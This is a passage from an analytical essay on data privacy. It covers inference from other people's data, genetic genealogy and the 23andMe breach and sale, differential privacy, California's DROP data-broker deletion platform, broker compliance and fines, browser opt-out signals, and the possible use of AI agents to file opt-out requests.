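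The table shows only half of the split they predict. The share of people who reveal everything also grows if the firm keeps its prices fixed, since there is less point in hiding a fact the firm can mostly guess. In their simulations, it grows with flexible prices too, as long as the firm cares about future profits. Such a firm deliberately learns more slowly than it could by offering less for sensitive facts at first, because each complete record improves its predictions and makes later customers more reluctant to share data. A broker that buys its records from other companies has much less reason to slow its learning, since it doesn't need the consent of the people described.

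### What a buyer learns about someone who refuses

In both models, the lowest price a person will accept for her data is her privacy value multiplied by the extra information the data reveals. The models differ in what the buyer knows if she refuses to sell. In one, Ruth's data reveals a lot about Nora whether or not Nora sells. In *Digital Hermits*, a firm learns nothing about a customer who shares nothing, however much data it has on other people, so withdrawing completely always protects her privacy.

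The two cases fit into one formula. Let B be the leaked information about Nora's migraines if she withholds everything, and let L be the leaked information if she shares one harmless record, such as her grocery purchases. The least she will accept for the record is

v × (L − B)

If L is 0.25 and B is 0, she wants 0.25v. If better models raise L to 0.81 and leave B at 0, she wants 0.81v, as the hermits do. If they also raise B to 0.70, she wants only 0.11v, which is similar to Acemoglu and colleagues' result.

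Cheaper compilation probably raises B most for people who have left a long public trail, and for typical facts that are easy to predict, such as Nora's income. B should stay low for surprising facts, such as a visit to a clinic. Both models may therefore be right, but for different facts about the same person.

Both models also imply that controlling one's own records does not give a person full control over what firms can infer about them. The published version of the hermits paper, *Frontiers* (2024), suggests that recent privacy policies may be misplaced because they regulate data rather than the inferences firms draw from it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise argues that rules must regulate inference to be effective.

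Current prices cannot show which effect is stronger. Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025), in *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data*, studied the lowest price at which people would sell a package of their X data and found that marketplaces can make people more willing to share at low prices. Low prices are equally consistent with people caring little about privacy (a small v) and with people caring a lot but thinking that the buyer can learn most of the information anyway (a B close to L).

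To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign sellers to three groups. They could tell the first that the buyer already has data on many people like them, show the second what a model can infer from posts that look harmless, and tell the third nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that the first group will ask for less than the group told nothing. *Digital Hermits* predicts that the second will ask for more or refuse to sell.

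Researchers could also measure B and L directly with volunteers who agree to reveal the true answers. A model would first predict a sensitive fact about each volunteer from public pages and other people's data, then predict it again with one harmless record added. The profiling experiments with volunteers were similar but did not compare what an agent could infer with and without a particular record. Repeating the test with older and newer models would show whether B or L is rising faster.

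People's awareness of what models can infer matters as much as the models' abilities. All of these theories assume that people know roughly what a buyer can infer from their data, which is a lot to expect of someone signing up for a loyalty card. A person who doesn't realise that her grocery purchases reveal her illness will ask too little for the data. Someone who knows this, but doesn't realise that the buyer has already inferred the illness from other sources, will ask too much and may turn down money to protect information the buyer already has.

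*Digital Hermits* predicts that as inference improves, a growing share of new customers will refuse to share even harmless data, and fewer will share some data but not all. Companies could check this in their own records. A rise in refusals alone would be weak evidence, because a new law or a more visible "reject all" button could also cause it. The evidence would be stronger if the rise were concentrated among people who had learned what their harmless data reveals.

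## Whether privacy is a collective good

A cousin's saliva sample or a colleague's purchases can reveal information about Nora Ellis, so part of her privacy depends on what other people do. The political scientist Priscilla Regan argued in 1995 that it was becoming hard for anyone to have privacy unless everyone had some minimum of it. If she was right, people who each look after only their own data will protect privacy too little.

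A collective good, which economists call a public good, has two properties. One person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and nobody can stop a member of the group from benefiting. A flood wall protects every house behind it, including those whose owners refused to pay. Each owner therefore has a reason to let the others pay, so the wall may never get built.

An externality differs from a collective good because it is an effect of one person's action. A neighbour who posts a photograph of Nora's front door harms her without destroying any protection that a group shared. A fishery is not a collective good either, since each catch leaves fewer fish for everyone else. Hirsch (2016), in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, compares users' trust in digital companies to a fishery, because it recovers from moderate exploitation but can collapse if companies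 take too much. Some goods serve many people at once, but only members. If Nora's migraine forum hid its posts from outsiders, all its members would be better protected, but the moderators could still expel one of them.

Jack Hirshleifer, who had disagreed with Posner and Stigler about privacy, pointed out in 1983 that the supply of a collective good is not always the sum of individual contributions. Every car left at home makes the air a little cleaner, but on an island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Other goods provide no benefit until a minimum number of people contribute.

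These differences affect whether it makes sense for one person to be careful. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes an example from the law professor Omri Ben-Shahar, in which the running app Strava revealed secret military bases by publishing the routes that soldiers ran. A soldier who left his phone in his locker gained nothing if others on the base took theirs running.

### A home address

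The privacy of Nora's home address fits the definition of a collective good badly. Her neighbour can get his address taken off a people-search website without making hers any harder to find. Governments can also protect some addresses and not others. For example, many American states give people fleeing abuse a substitute address for official mail.

A household has one address, so one careless housemate can reveal it for everyone who lives there. But a household is small enough for its members to agree on when to give it out.

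### A relative's DNA

*My sister's keeper?* warned in 2008 that insurers setting premiums for life or disability cover could use what one sibling's DNA revealed about another.

Yaniv Erlich and colleagues showed in 2018 that the problem extends to distant relatives. They compared an anonymous woman's genetic data from a research study with GEDmatch, a website where people upload their DNA results to find relatives, and worked out her surname from the relatives they found there. According to *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets*, a database that covers 2% of a population should include a third cousin of nearly everyone in that population.

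A third cousin shares a pair of great-great-grandparents with the target, so a DNA match to one doesn't identify the target by itself. Someone still has to use public records to trace those ancestors' descendants and find the one whose age, sex and location fit. This is ordinary compilation, which agents should make cheaper.

A calculation shows why 2% is enough. Suppose that Nora has 200 third cousins and that each is in the database with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is in the database is 1 − (1 − q)²⁰⁰, which is about 98% when q is 2%.

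| Share of the population in the database | Chance that it contains a third cousin |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 4% | More than 99.9% |

When the database is small, each relative who stays out of it helps to hide the whole family. Once it covers 4% of the population, one relative's refusal makes almost no difference. Real families don't follow this pattern exactly, because relatives often take tests together and people whose communities rarely buy tests are harder to find.

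Police have searched genealogy databases for suspects' relatives since 2018. That year, *The law of genetic privacy* recounts, they traced the Golden State Killer, a Californian murderer and rapist, through a fourth cousin on GEDmatch. Older police databases record too little of each person's DNA to find such distant relatives.

Being hard to find through DNA therefore has both properties of a collective good. Nora's relatives all have this protection or all lack it, and she cannot keep it by refusing a test. The privacy of her genetic risk of disease depends mainly on a few close relatives. A sister shares about half of her DNA, while a third cousin shares less than 1% on average, which is enough to locate her but reveals almost nothing about her health.

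### What happened at 23andMe

The 2023 breach of the genetic testing company 23andMe is an example of both problems. Between April and September, a hacker used passwords stolen from other websites to get into 18,222 customers' accounts. Many customers had turned on a feature that showed their names, locations and family connections to genetic relatives, so the hacker could use these accounts to reach the data of almost 7 million people, roughly 380 for each account.

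The safety of the other customers thus depended on the least careful ones. The company had about 15 million customers, so the hacker broke into roughly one account in 800. If those accounts had been spread evenly, a customer with an excellent password and 1,000 matches would still have had about a 70% chance that at least one of her matches was hacked. She could have avoided this risk by leaving the feature off, but she would have given up the chance to find relatives.

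23andMe could have protected everyone by requiring a second login step, but it didn't because it wanted to avoid friction for users, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025). Fewer than 22% of customers had chosen to use a second step or to sign in through another company's account.

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and put its business up for sale, including its customers' genetic data. State attorneys general advised people to delete their accounts. By the sale hearing in June, about 1.9 million customers, or roughly one in eight, had done so and about 13 million remained, according to the opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*.

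TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the auction with a bid of $305 million, or about $23 for each remaining customer. That price covered the whole business, including its brand, laboratory samples and telehealth service, so it overstates what the data sold for. The price was also unstable, as the auction had opened in May at $52 million, or $4 a customer.

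Bids for 23andMe rose sixfold even though customers had been deleting their data. Competition between two determined buyers explains much of the increase, so the bids can't show how much each deletion reduced the company's value. But a rule covering all customers would probably have lowered the price. Luis Salazar, a bankruptcy lawyer quoted in IAPP's *US officials question 23andMe's ability to navigate data protection during bankruptcy*, said that asking customers to opt in would significantly reduce the company's value. Most people ignore such requests, and the buyer would have lost the data of everyone who didn't answer.

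Neil Richards, the privacy ombudsman in the case, wanted the company to get each customer's express consent before transferring the data. Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale without it. He noted that TTAM could have taken over the reorganised company itself, in which case no data would have moved and state laws requiring consent to a transfer would not have applied. He added that Californian customers could still delete their data at any time, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025).

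When a customer deletes her account, 23andMe discards her saliva sample and withdraws her from research, according to its *Privacy Statement* (2026). But the company keeps some information for legal purposes, and a federal law requires laboratories to preserve test results for two years. Deletion also cannot recall the 1.1 million profiles that appeared online after the breach (Law360, *23AndMe's Ch. 11 Sale Hinges On Patchwork Of Privacy Laws*).

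Deletion did least to stop people from being found through their relatives. If all the customers were American, which slightly overstates the coverage, the deletions cut the share of the population in the database from about 4.4% to 3.8%. In the calculation above, the chance that the database contains one of Nora's third cousins stays above 99.9%. More than 90% of customers would have had to delete their data to bring that chance below half.

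Whoever holds a genetic database decides whether police may search it for genealogical matches. The Petrie-Flom Center (2025) corrected reports that 23andMe was a police genealogy site and had helped to catch the Golden State Killer. But customers who stayed with 23andMe rely on its new owner to keep the policy of not offering such searches.

The most useful protection in the sale was TTAM's promise not to share personal information with insurance companies, which no customer could have negotiated alone. Federal law on genetic discrimination does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, as the law professor Glenn Cohen testified at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *23 and You* (2026). The promise covers every customer and also protects their relatives. But it may be hard to enforce. Brook Gotberg, a bankruptcy scholar, told the same hearing that a company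 could choose to break a privacy policy and face a claim for damages, and that she knew of no final ruling on how much those damages would be.

The compensation for the breach suggests they might be small. *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports $47 million for customers in a class action, which is less than $7 per person affected, and $18 million for 42 attorneys general. The states got so little because the bankrupt company had little left. TTAM, now called 23andMe Research Institute, has the data.

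### Traits predicted from friends

In 2009, the MIT students used Facebook friends to predict a single trait, men's sexuality. In 2019, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell studied how much a person's contacts reveal in general. They measured how well a Twitter user's writing could be predicted from her own past posts and, separately, from her contacts' posts. The contacts' posts alone supplied about 95% of the possible predictive accuracy, and eight or nine contacts were enough to predict her writing as well as her own posts did.

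This result is weaker evidence on privacy than it sounds, because the study estimated an upper limit on how well any method could predict a person's next words. Someone could predict Nora's next words well without learning that she has migraines. The 2009 work concerned a sensitive trait, but it depended on friends who disclosed theirs. If Nora's friends never mention health, their posts will reveal little about her migraines.

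Nora's friends supply the clues about her, and she could ask them to be discreet. But to make a prediction from those clues, the buyer also needs to know how friends' traits relate to a person's own, and it learns that from strangers. Nora can't ask those strangers to be discreet, and her own silence does not affect what they reveal.

### Hiding each person but not the pattern

Companies and statistical agencies often promise to protect individuals by using differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that a result is almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included. Formally, if D and D′ are data sets that differ in one person's data, then for every set of possible results S

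P(result in S, using D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, using D′)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about that person from the result.

The economist Maximilian Kasy, in *Individual property rights or collective democratic governance?*, argues that differential privacy can leave people worse off as a group. He imagines employers who want to avoid hiring people who will have children or care for relatives. Job seekers would normally keep their plans to themselves, but differential privacy makes it safe for each of them to answer. Once enough have answered, a model can learn how those plans relate to facts employers can already see, such as age and education. It can then predict the plans of any applicant, including one who refused to take part.

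A version with coins shows how both things can be true. Suppose each job seeker secretly tosses a coin before saying whether she plans to have a child within three years. On heads she answers truthfully. On tails she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. Someone who plans a child then says yes 75% of the time, and someone who doesn't says yes 25% of the time, so e^ε, the ratio of the two, is 3. Nobody can be sure from one answer whether she plans a child.

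The noise from the coins cancels out across a group. If 10,000 married 30-year-old women answer and 55% say yes, an employer can subtract the 25 points that come from the coins and double the remainder to get 60%. That estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth. The employer can then use it to guess the plans of a married 30-year-old woman who never saw the survey. One woman's refusal to answer would have changed the estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point, so she has little reason to turn down $5 for taking part.

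Kasy compares differential privacy to subsidizing carbon emissions to compensate people for climate change. Differential privacy removes each person's reason to withhold data, but the harm comes from everyone's data combined. He adds that this problem doesn't arise when a fixed rule uses only the applicant's own data. For example, a lender that refuses anyone with two missed payments learns nothing about an applicant from her colleagues' data.

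The argument about what differential privacy leaves out is sound, but the example does not quite show that job seekers lose as a group. If the employer turns down a future mother, someone else presumably gets the job. The clear losers are the people the model picks out. Job seekers as a whole lose only if employers also use the predictions to pay less or leave jobs unfilled, or if society has reason to care more about parents' employment than about that of the people hired in their place.

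Employers could also learn much of this elsewhere. Official statistics already show at what ages people have children, so refusing the survey would only keep the employer from making a better estimate. Kasy concludes that the people the data describes should decide together how others use it, for instance through citizens' councils.

### Whether groups protect themselves

Fairfield and Engel (2015), in *Privacy as a Public Good*, are more hopeful about what people can do without the state. They rely on experiments in which players choose how much to give to a common pot. In a typical version, four players each have 20 tokens, and each token put in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. The group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one given, but the giver gets only 0.4, so a selfish player gives nothing. Real players give far more, and Fairfield and Engel report that they do better when they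 can communicate or punish those who hold back.

Those conditions could exist on Nora's migraine forum. Members could agree not to name employers or towns, and moderators could remove posts that do. By contrast, her 200 third cousins mostly don't know she exists, and none of them can see who has sent off a saliva sample. Regan (2016), in *Response to Privacy as a Public Good*, asks Fairfield and Engel to clarify what they mean by a group and say more about the platforms where groups meet. The definition matters here because the people whose data exposes Nora are mostly a group only in the statistical sense.

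In Zweifel-Keegan's summary, the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that when people disclose something about themselves, they normally add to a data set used to make predictions about everyone who resembles them, so the law should not treat disclosure as a private matter between a person and a company. Julie Cohen (2013) makes the broader claim that privacy protects the play and experimentation that produce new ideas. If she is right, everyone benefits from living among people who are free to experiment, and that benefit has both properties of a collective good. But nobody has measured it, so it is hard to know how much weight it should carry against a cheaper loan or a new drug.

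Ben-Shahar accepts that data can pollute, but he sees an externality only when its use harms bystanders or society at large. In his view, somebody who feels watched, or who pays more because a shop knows her tastes, has made a bad deal. This is a fair reply to Nora if the supermarket charges her more because of data from her own loyalty card. It fails if the supermarket predicts her tastes from her neighbours' cards, because she made no deal and is a bystander by his own definition.

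### What everyone gains from disclosure

Research produces collective goods from the same data. Joseph Selsavage, 23andMe's interim chief executive, told the Senate hearing that over 80% of its customers had agreed to take part in research and that the company had published 293 papers since 2010. If one of those papers leads to a treatment for Parkinson's disease, people who never took a test can benefit. So a customer who withdraws her data contributes to her family's privacy but leaves other customers to supply the data for research.

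The same is true of genetic searches. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* (Di Scala, Grisedale and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of these searches in cases of missing people and unidentified remains. Each person who uploads DNA makes it easier to identify a relative's body, but also a living relative who wants to stay hidden. GEDmatch's founders have said that more people support its use to catch criminals than object, though the founders are hardly neutral.

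Fraud control, one of the uses of brokers' data that the FTC identified, also depends on many people's records. A bank can recognise a stolen identity because it knows what ordinary applications look like. Honest borrowers, including those who share little, pay less when the bank loses less to fraud. If fraudsters alone could opt out, everyone else would pay for the resulting losses.

Although the loss of privacy is still collective, these gains are a reason to limit particular uses of shared data, as TTAM's promise about insurers does, rather than to stop people from sharing it.

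### The kinds that fit

One practical test is to ask whether a person could have a privacy protection while the rest of the group went without it. If so, it is an individual good. A resident could have a hidden address in a city where everyone else's is public. A patient could keep her diagnosis between herself and her neurologist, as long as nothing else she does reveals it. Most of the things people call secrets are also individual goods.

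A woman is easy to trace through DNA if hundreds of her relatives are in a database, and an employer can predict her behavior if it has learned the pattern from thousands of women like her. Protection from either is a collective good in the strict sense, and depends on databases staying below a threshold that they have probably already passed. Protection from what her friends reveal is only partly collective, because she can influence her friends but not the strangers whose data trained the model on what friends have in common.

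The high cost of compiling a file on someone was also a collective good, although nobody set out to provide it. When an investigator charged hundreds of dollars a day, that cost protected Nora and her neighbours equally, and protecting one of them didn't reduce the protection of the others. Individuals didn't create this protection, so none of them can restore it by being more careful.

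## Whether people opt out and brokers comply

A file on Nora Ellis no longer costs hundreds of dollars, but she can ask the companies that hold one to delete it. Californians have had this right since 2020. Using it was so tedious that few people tried, and hardly anyone checked whether brokers complied.

### One broker at a time

Until 2026, a Californian had to send a separate request to each of more than 500 brokers, according to The Markup's *How Californians can use a new state website* (2026). At ten minutes a broker, which seems optimistic, that would take more than 83 hours.

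Some brokers also made their forms hard to find. In August 2025, The Markup and its parent newsroom, CalMatters, identified 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code telling search engines not to list them. Twelve soon removed the code, and US Senator Maggie Hassan pressed five of the largest to do the same. By May 2026 only eight of the 35 still used it, according to The Markup's *It’s easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026). One of them, Fideo, said it wanted people to start from its homepage, where they would find instructions. BrightCheck no longer hides its form, but the form is broken.

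Other brokers didn't answer. In *Consumer Beware!* (2025), Elina van Kempen and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, asked all 543 brokers then on the state's register what data they held on the person asking. More than 40% never replied, although the law requires them to. Some that did reply asked for personal details they had not previously collected, so Nora could give a broker new information while trying to find out what it already had. The study covered only requests to see data, but a broker that ignores those probably ignores deletion requests too.

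People can also pay a service to opt out for them. In 2024 Consumer Reports tested seven services that remove their customers from people-search websites. Within four months, the services had removed 117 of 332 listings, or 35%, while requests filed by hand removed about 70%. The two best services came close to the manual rate, and one of them cost about $20 a year, so price was a poor guide to quality.

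### One request to every broker

California's Delete Act of 2023 required CalPrivacy to let people replace separate requests to each broker with a single request. Its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) opened on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Using DROP is free and takes less than ten minutes.

Nora first proves her California residency through a separate state system, which shares with DROP only whether she qualifies. According to CalPrivacy's *How DROP works*, she then needs to enter only her name, date of birth and ZIP code. She can add email addresses, phone numbers, former names, her phone's advertising ID, her television's identifier and her car's vehicle identification number. She gets a code that lets her check what each broker reports having done.

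Before brokers receive these details, DROP puts each one through a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters that looks random. The same text always gives the same string, so each broker hashes its own records in the same way and looks for identical strings. The function can't be reversed, so in principle a broker learns nothing about people it has no record of.

Hashing protects phone numbers less well. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, so a broker could hash them all and see which ones appear on the list, unless the hash function is deliberately slow. The rules forbid brokers from using the list for anything except deletion, so phone numbers are protected partly by law.

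### Why a request can miss

Hashed details match only if they were identical before hashing. CalPrivacy's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, the regulation that governs DROP, requires brokers to standardize their records first, so that "Björn O'Connor-López" becomes "bjornoconnorlopez" and a date of birth becomes eight digits. Where a list combines several details, the broker hashes the first name, last name, date of birth and ZIP code separately, joins the results and hashes them again. If any one of the four is different, the final string is completely different, and the broker cannot tell a nearly matching record from an unrelated one.

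This matters for Nora because she is divorced. A broker that has her under her married name or at her old address won't find her unless she remembers to enter the old name and ZIP code. The company behind the weather app's location code may know only her phone's advertising ID. If so, and she leaves the optional field for that ID blank, the company will truthfully report "record not found" and keep selling her location data.

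An earlier draft of the rules would have treated two records as a match if more than half of the identifiers agreed. CalPrivacy dropped that threshold, and the advertising industry thanked it for removing the proposed matching standards. There was a reasonable argument for dropping it, since a loose rule would sometimes delete the wrong person's data. But without it, a broker trying to delete Nora's file can miss it because of one old ZIP code, even though someone compiling a file on her can use an agent that connects a nickname, a night shift and a heatwave. The regulation does require brokers to apply any other standardisation that they know will produce more matches, but it's not obvious how anyone would prove what a broker knew.

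If several people share an identifier, such as a family phone number, the broker must stop selling or sharing the data of everyone linked to it, instead of deleting that data. If Nora enters a number she once shared with her former husband, she could stop a broker from selling his data too. This data externality favours privacy, though he might have preferred to decide for himself.

### The 45-day cycle and what brokers may keep

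A broker must download the list at least every 45 days, process the new requests and report what it did the next time it logs in, so Nora might wait up to 90 days for an answer. Her request stays in force after that. A broker that found nothing must keep the hashed list and check any new records against it before selling them, and a new broker must start using DROP within 45 days of starting business. These rules address a weakness of the old system, which let a broker delete a record and buy it again a month later.

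Brokers must delete their inferences as well as their records, including any guess that rests even partly on data bought from others. The request doesn't cover public records, such as Nora's deed and divorce papers, or anything she gave the company directly as a customer. Brokers may also keep data they need for purposes the law lists. If everything a broker holds on her is exempt, her status reads "exempted". Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a series on the blog of the app company Sirveil, points out that a broker can also still hold exempt records and backup copies when the status reads "deleted", and that "exempted" doesn't tell her which exemption the broker relied on, so she has no way to dispute it.

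DROP does not cover the supermarket, which is not a data broker. Nora can ask the supermarket to delete the data it collected from her, but until the end of 2026 it can refuse to delete data it bought about her from someone else. From 1 January 2027, a law signed in September will extend her deletion right to the bought data, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and New Jersey already had this broader right.

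### How many people have asked

The January figure below comes from the California Department of Technology's *California gives residents new control over who profits from their personal data* (2026). The later figures come from CalPrivacy, starting with *Privacy Momentum Builds* (2026). The shares are based on an assumed population of 39.5 million.

| Date in 2026 | People signed up | Share of Californians |
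|---|---|---|
| January | More than 155,000 | 0.4% |
| 2 June | More than 300,000 | 0.8% |
| 10 July | More than 325,000 | 0.8% |
| Start of October | More than 550,000 | 1.4% |
| 24 November | More than 600,000 | 1.5% |

Sign-ups jumped around the time brokers had to start deleting data, then slowed. At the average pace from July to November, about 730,000 a year, it would take 26 years for half the state to sign up.

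The time it takes to opt out has fallen from about 83 hours to less than ten minutes, a larger drop than in the cost of compiling a file, yet 98 or 99 percent of people have not done it. Effort can therefore no longer be the main obstacle. Presumably some people have never heard of DROP, and others don't mind what brokers do or doubt that a request will help. Bloomberg Government reported earlier in the year that most brokers on the register received few opt-out requests before DROP.

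To see how much this matters, let s be the share of people who ask, f the share of their files that brokers find, and h the share of found files that brokers actually delete. Then

share of all files deleted = s × f × h

If brokers found 70% of the files and actually deleted 70% of those, DROP would remove about 0.7% of brokers' files on Californians at current sign-up rates. If they found and deleted every one, it would remove 1.5%. Better matching and stricter enforcement can therefore only about double the effect on the market, while sign-ups could rise more than sixtyfold. Once Nora has signed up, the removal of her own files depends only on whether brokers find them (f) and delete them (h).

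### What the deletion counts can show

By early October, 99% of users had had information deleted by at least one broker and 70% by 100 or more, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the average was more than 200 deletions per user by late November. That is about 120 million deletions in under four months, and letters to individual brokers probably could not have produced anything close to it.

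DROP sends each request to about 660 brokers, so 200 deletions means that at most 30% of them deleted something. The rest may have had nothing they were required to delete. Many brokers specialise, for example in business contacts or in one industry, and may have no record of Nora. Others hold only exempt records. But a broker also reports "record not found" when her old ZIP code prevents a match, and a dishonest broker would report the same thing to keep her file. CalPrivacy publishes the number of deletions but not how many requests ended in each of the other statuses. Tobin asks it to publish the counts for every status. That would help, though the counts would still rely on brokers' own reports, and CalPrivacy has already caught some brokers putting wrong information on the register.

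Poor matching would be fairly easy to measure. Volunteers could sign up with only a name, date of birth and ZIP code, wait for the results, then add their other identifiers one at a time. Each broker that changed from "not found" to "deleted" would have had a file that the first request missed. CalPrivacy may already have this data, because users can return and add details at any time.

It takes an outsider to catch a broker that lies about complying. In June The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked readers to request their files from some of the largest brokers, sign up for DROP, and request the files again after the August deadline. The results do not seem to be out yet. Comparing the files should expose careless brokers that leave data in place and then disclose it, but it will be less good at exposing dishonest ones, since a broker that hides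 a file from the state can also hide it from the reader. A stronger test would be to buy data, as Sherman et al. did, from a list that should otherwise include volunteers who had used DROP, and look for their names.

### What a broker risks by ignoring a request

So far CalPrivacy has mostly punished brokers for not registering, which carries a fine of $200 a day. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here* lists fines of $56,600 for ROR Partners (equal to 283 days at that rate), $55,400 for Accurate Append and about $35,000 each for Growbots and UpLead. It also reports that Background Alert agreed to shut down through 2028. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports that in September a Virginia broker agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and promised to honour DROP requests. Enforcement may be having some effect, as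 the number of brokers that DROP reaches rose from about 580 in June to more than 660 in October.

CalPrivacy has collected much more from ordinary companies under the state's general privacy law. Its *Board decisions* lists $1.35 million from the retailer Tractor Supply, $1.1 million from the youth sports company PlayOn, and a fine for Ford, which had made opting out harder than necessary. FedEx agreed in November to pay almost $3 million.

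No decision up to the end of August can have punished a broker for ignoring DROP, because the first 45-day cycle did not end until mid-September. The fine for that is $200 per request per day. In ABC7's *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026), the law professor Robin Feldman compared it to a parking meter that keeps running, with no cap.

Suppose a broker sells Nora's row to 100 customers a year at 20 cents each, for $20 in total. If it keeps the row for a year after she asks for deletion, it could be fined $73,000. Keeping the row loses money on average if the chance of paying the full fine is above about one in 3,650. On these numbers, a broker that expects even occasional checks would do better to delete the row, which is some reason to believe the reported figures.

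This calculation is less convincing for a broker that ignores every request. With 100,000 matching requests, it would owe $20 million a day, which is more than many small brokers are worth, and raising a fine beyond what a company can pay does not deter it further. Such a broker may also be abroad or may never have registered. The chance of getting caught is hard to estimate too, because independent audits begin only in 2028 and will take place every three years. CalPrivacy proposed rules for the audits in November 2026, and anyone may comment until 6 January 2027.

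### Signals from the browser

Nora has to know about DROP to use it. An opt-out signal requires less of her, because her browser sends it to every website she visits. The best known is Global Privacy Control, a setting that adds a short message to each page request saying that the user does not want her data sold or shared. California already requires companies to treat such a signal as a valid opt-out. Firefox, Brave and some other browsers have the setting, and the state's Opt Me Out Act requires every browser to offer one from January 2027.

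The details of what websites must do are still in dispute. On 4 December, CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would recognise Global Privacy Control by name and require websites to obey the signal before loading the trackers used for selling data. The rules would also clarify how the signal applies to pseudonymous profiles, which are attached to an identifier instead of a name, and to cookie syncing, in which two tracking companies match their identifiers for the same browser to pool their data. The comment period closes on 20 January 2027.

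The signal stops some new records from reaching brokers, and DROP removes old ones, but neither covers everything. The signal is a browser setting, so it has no effect on the weather app, which doesn't go through the browser. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have covered phone operating systems as well.

The 2027 rule also requires browsers to offer the setting but does not require them to switch it on, so where browsers put it could make a large difference to s. A setting that people see while installing a browser will probably attract more of them than DROP, a state website that they have to look for, but one buried in a menu may do no better. Researchers should be able to find out which happens within months, because websites can count how many Californian visitors send the signal.

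### Agents that file requests

A language model might be able to get Nora out of brokers' databases for about the $3 it costs another to compile a file on her, but it would save her little within DROP. The rules also keep agents, whether people or companies, from signing up the public in bulk. An agent may help someone only after the state has verified that the person lives in California, and either that person or the agent must tell CalPrivacy who the agent is.

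An agent would be more useful for requests that DROP doesn't cover. People in states without a similar system still have to ask each broker separately, as Californians do with shops, apps and unregistered websites. Brokers have hidden their opt-out pages to make them harder to find, but this would hardly slow an agent that works from California's register, which lists the brokers' web addresses. If filling in a form cost, say, 10 cents in model fees, requests to 600 brokers would cost $60. That is twenty times the cost of compiling one file, but far less than 83 hours of a person's time is worth.

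Passing a broker's checks is harder than filling in the opt-out form. Brokers can ask for a copy of an identity document, phone the person for confirmation or set a puzzle that blocks software. Some of these checks are justified, because an agent could just as easily file false requests in other people's names. DROP avoids the problem by checking residency once and forbidding brokers to contact people to verify their requests. A webform can be harder for an agent to use than an email address, so the 2027 requirement that online-only businesses offer something like a form may help people more than it helps their agents.

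Nobody seems to have published a test of AI agents that file opt-out requests. The nearest evidence is Consumer Reports' test of removal services, which were automated to varying degrees. The best did about as well as a person, and several did much worse. The tools have improved a lot since 2024, but the companies that receive the requests may be no more willing to comply.

Compiling also has an advantage that a lower price won't remove, because someone who wants Nora's phone number needs only one website that still lists it, while her agent has to get it removed from all of them. If 20 websites list the number and each has an independent 70% chance of removing it, an average of about six will still list it, and the chance that all 20 remove it is less than one in a thousand. With three websites, the chance that all of them remove it is 34%.

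To measure how much agents help, researchers could repeat the Irvine study with volunteers, randomly assigning each broker to receive its request from an agent or a person. They could record the cost, the share of requests that go through and the share of files that disappear. If agents and people got similar answers, the brokers would be responsible for the remaining failures. If agents did worse, the regulator would have reason to look at the obstacles that block programs, because those obstacles would be keeping opt-outs expensive while compiling data gets cheaper.

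## What an opt-out achieves when it is honoured

Suppose every broker finds Nora Ellis's file and deletes it, and every website obeys the opt-out signal from her browser. A sceptic could still argue that she has gained very little:

1. Buyers can learn about her from sources that her request does not cover.
2. Models can infer most of what she withdrew from those sources.
3. Her request does not change what other people share.
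4. Sellers may offer her worse deals than they offer people who share.

On this view, her file soon fills up again, she cannot stop it, and she pays more at the shops because she tried to.

Most of the evidence comes from two occasions when a great many people suddenly got the chance to refuse tracking. In May 2018 the GDPR began requiring websites in the EU to get consent for tracking. In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. In both cases millions of people refused together, so we can learn much less from them about what happens when Nora refuses alone.

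### Sources that remain

The sceptic is right that other sources remain. Nora's request doesn't cover her deed or anything she gave the supermarket directly, and many sellers don't need a broker. FTC staff (2025) reviewed documents from six companies that offer pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey. These companies' clients often appeared to supply their own customer data.

Apple's prompt left gaps too. Before 2021, apps could read an iPhone's advertising ID by default. Kollnig and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, found that the prompt blocked access to the ID, but that apps contained on average about as many tracking libraries as before, which are ready-made code that reports users' activity to other companies. Many apps still collected details that can identify a phone with fair probability, a technique called fingerprinting. Some broke Apple's rules by using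 code on their servers to agree on a shared identifier. The rules also exempted credit scoring and a company's tracking of people within its own services.

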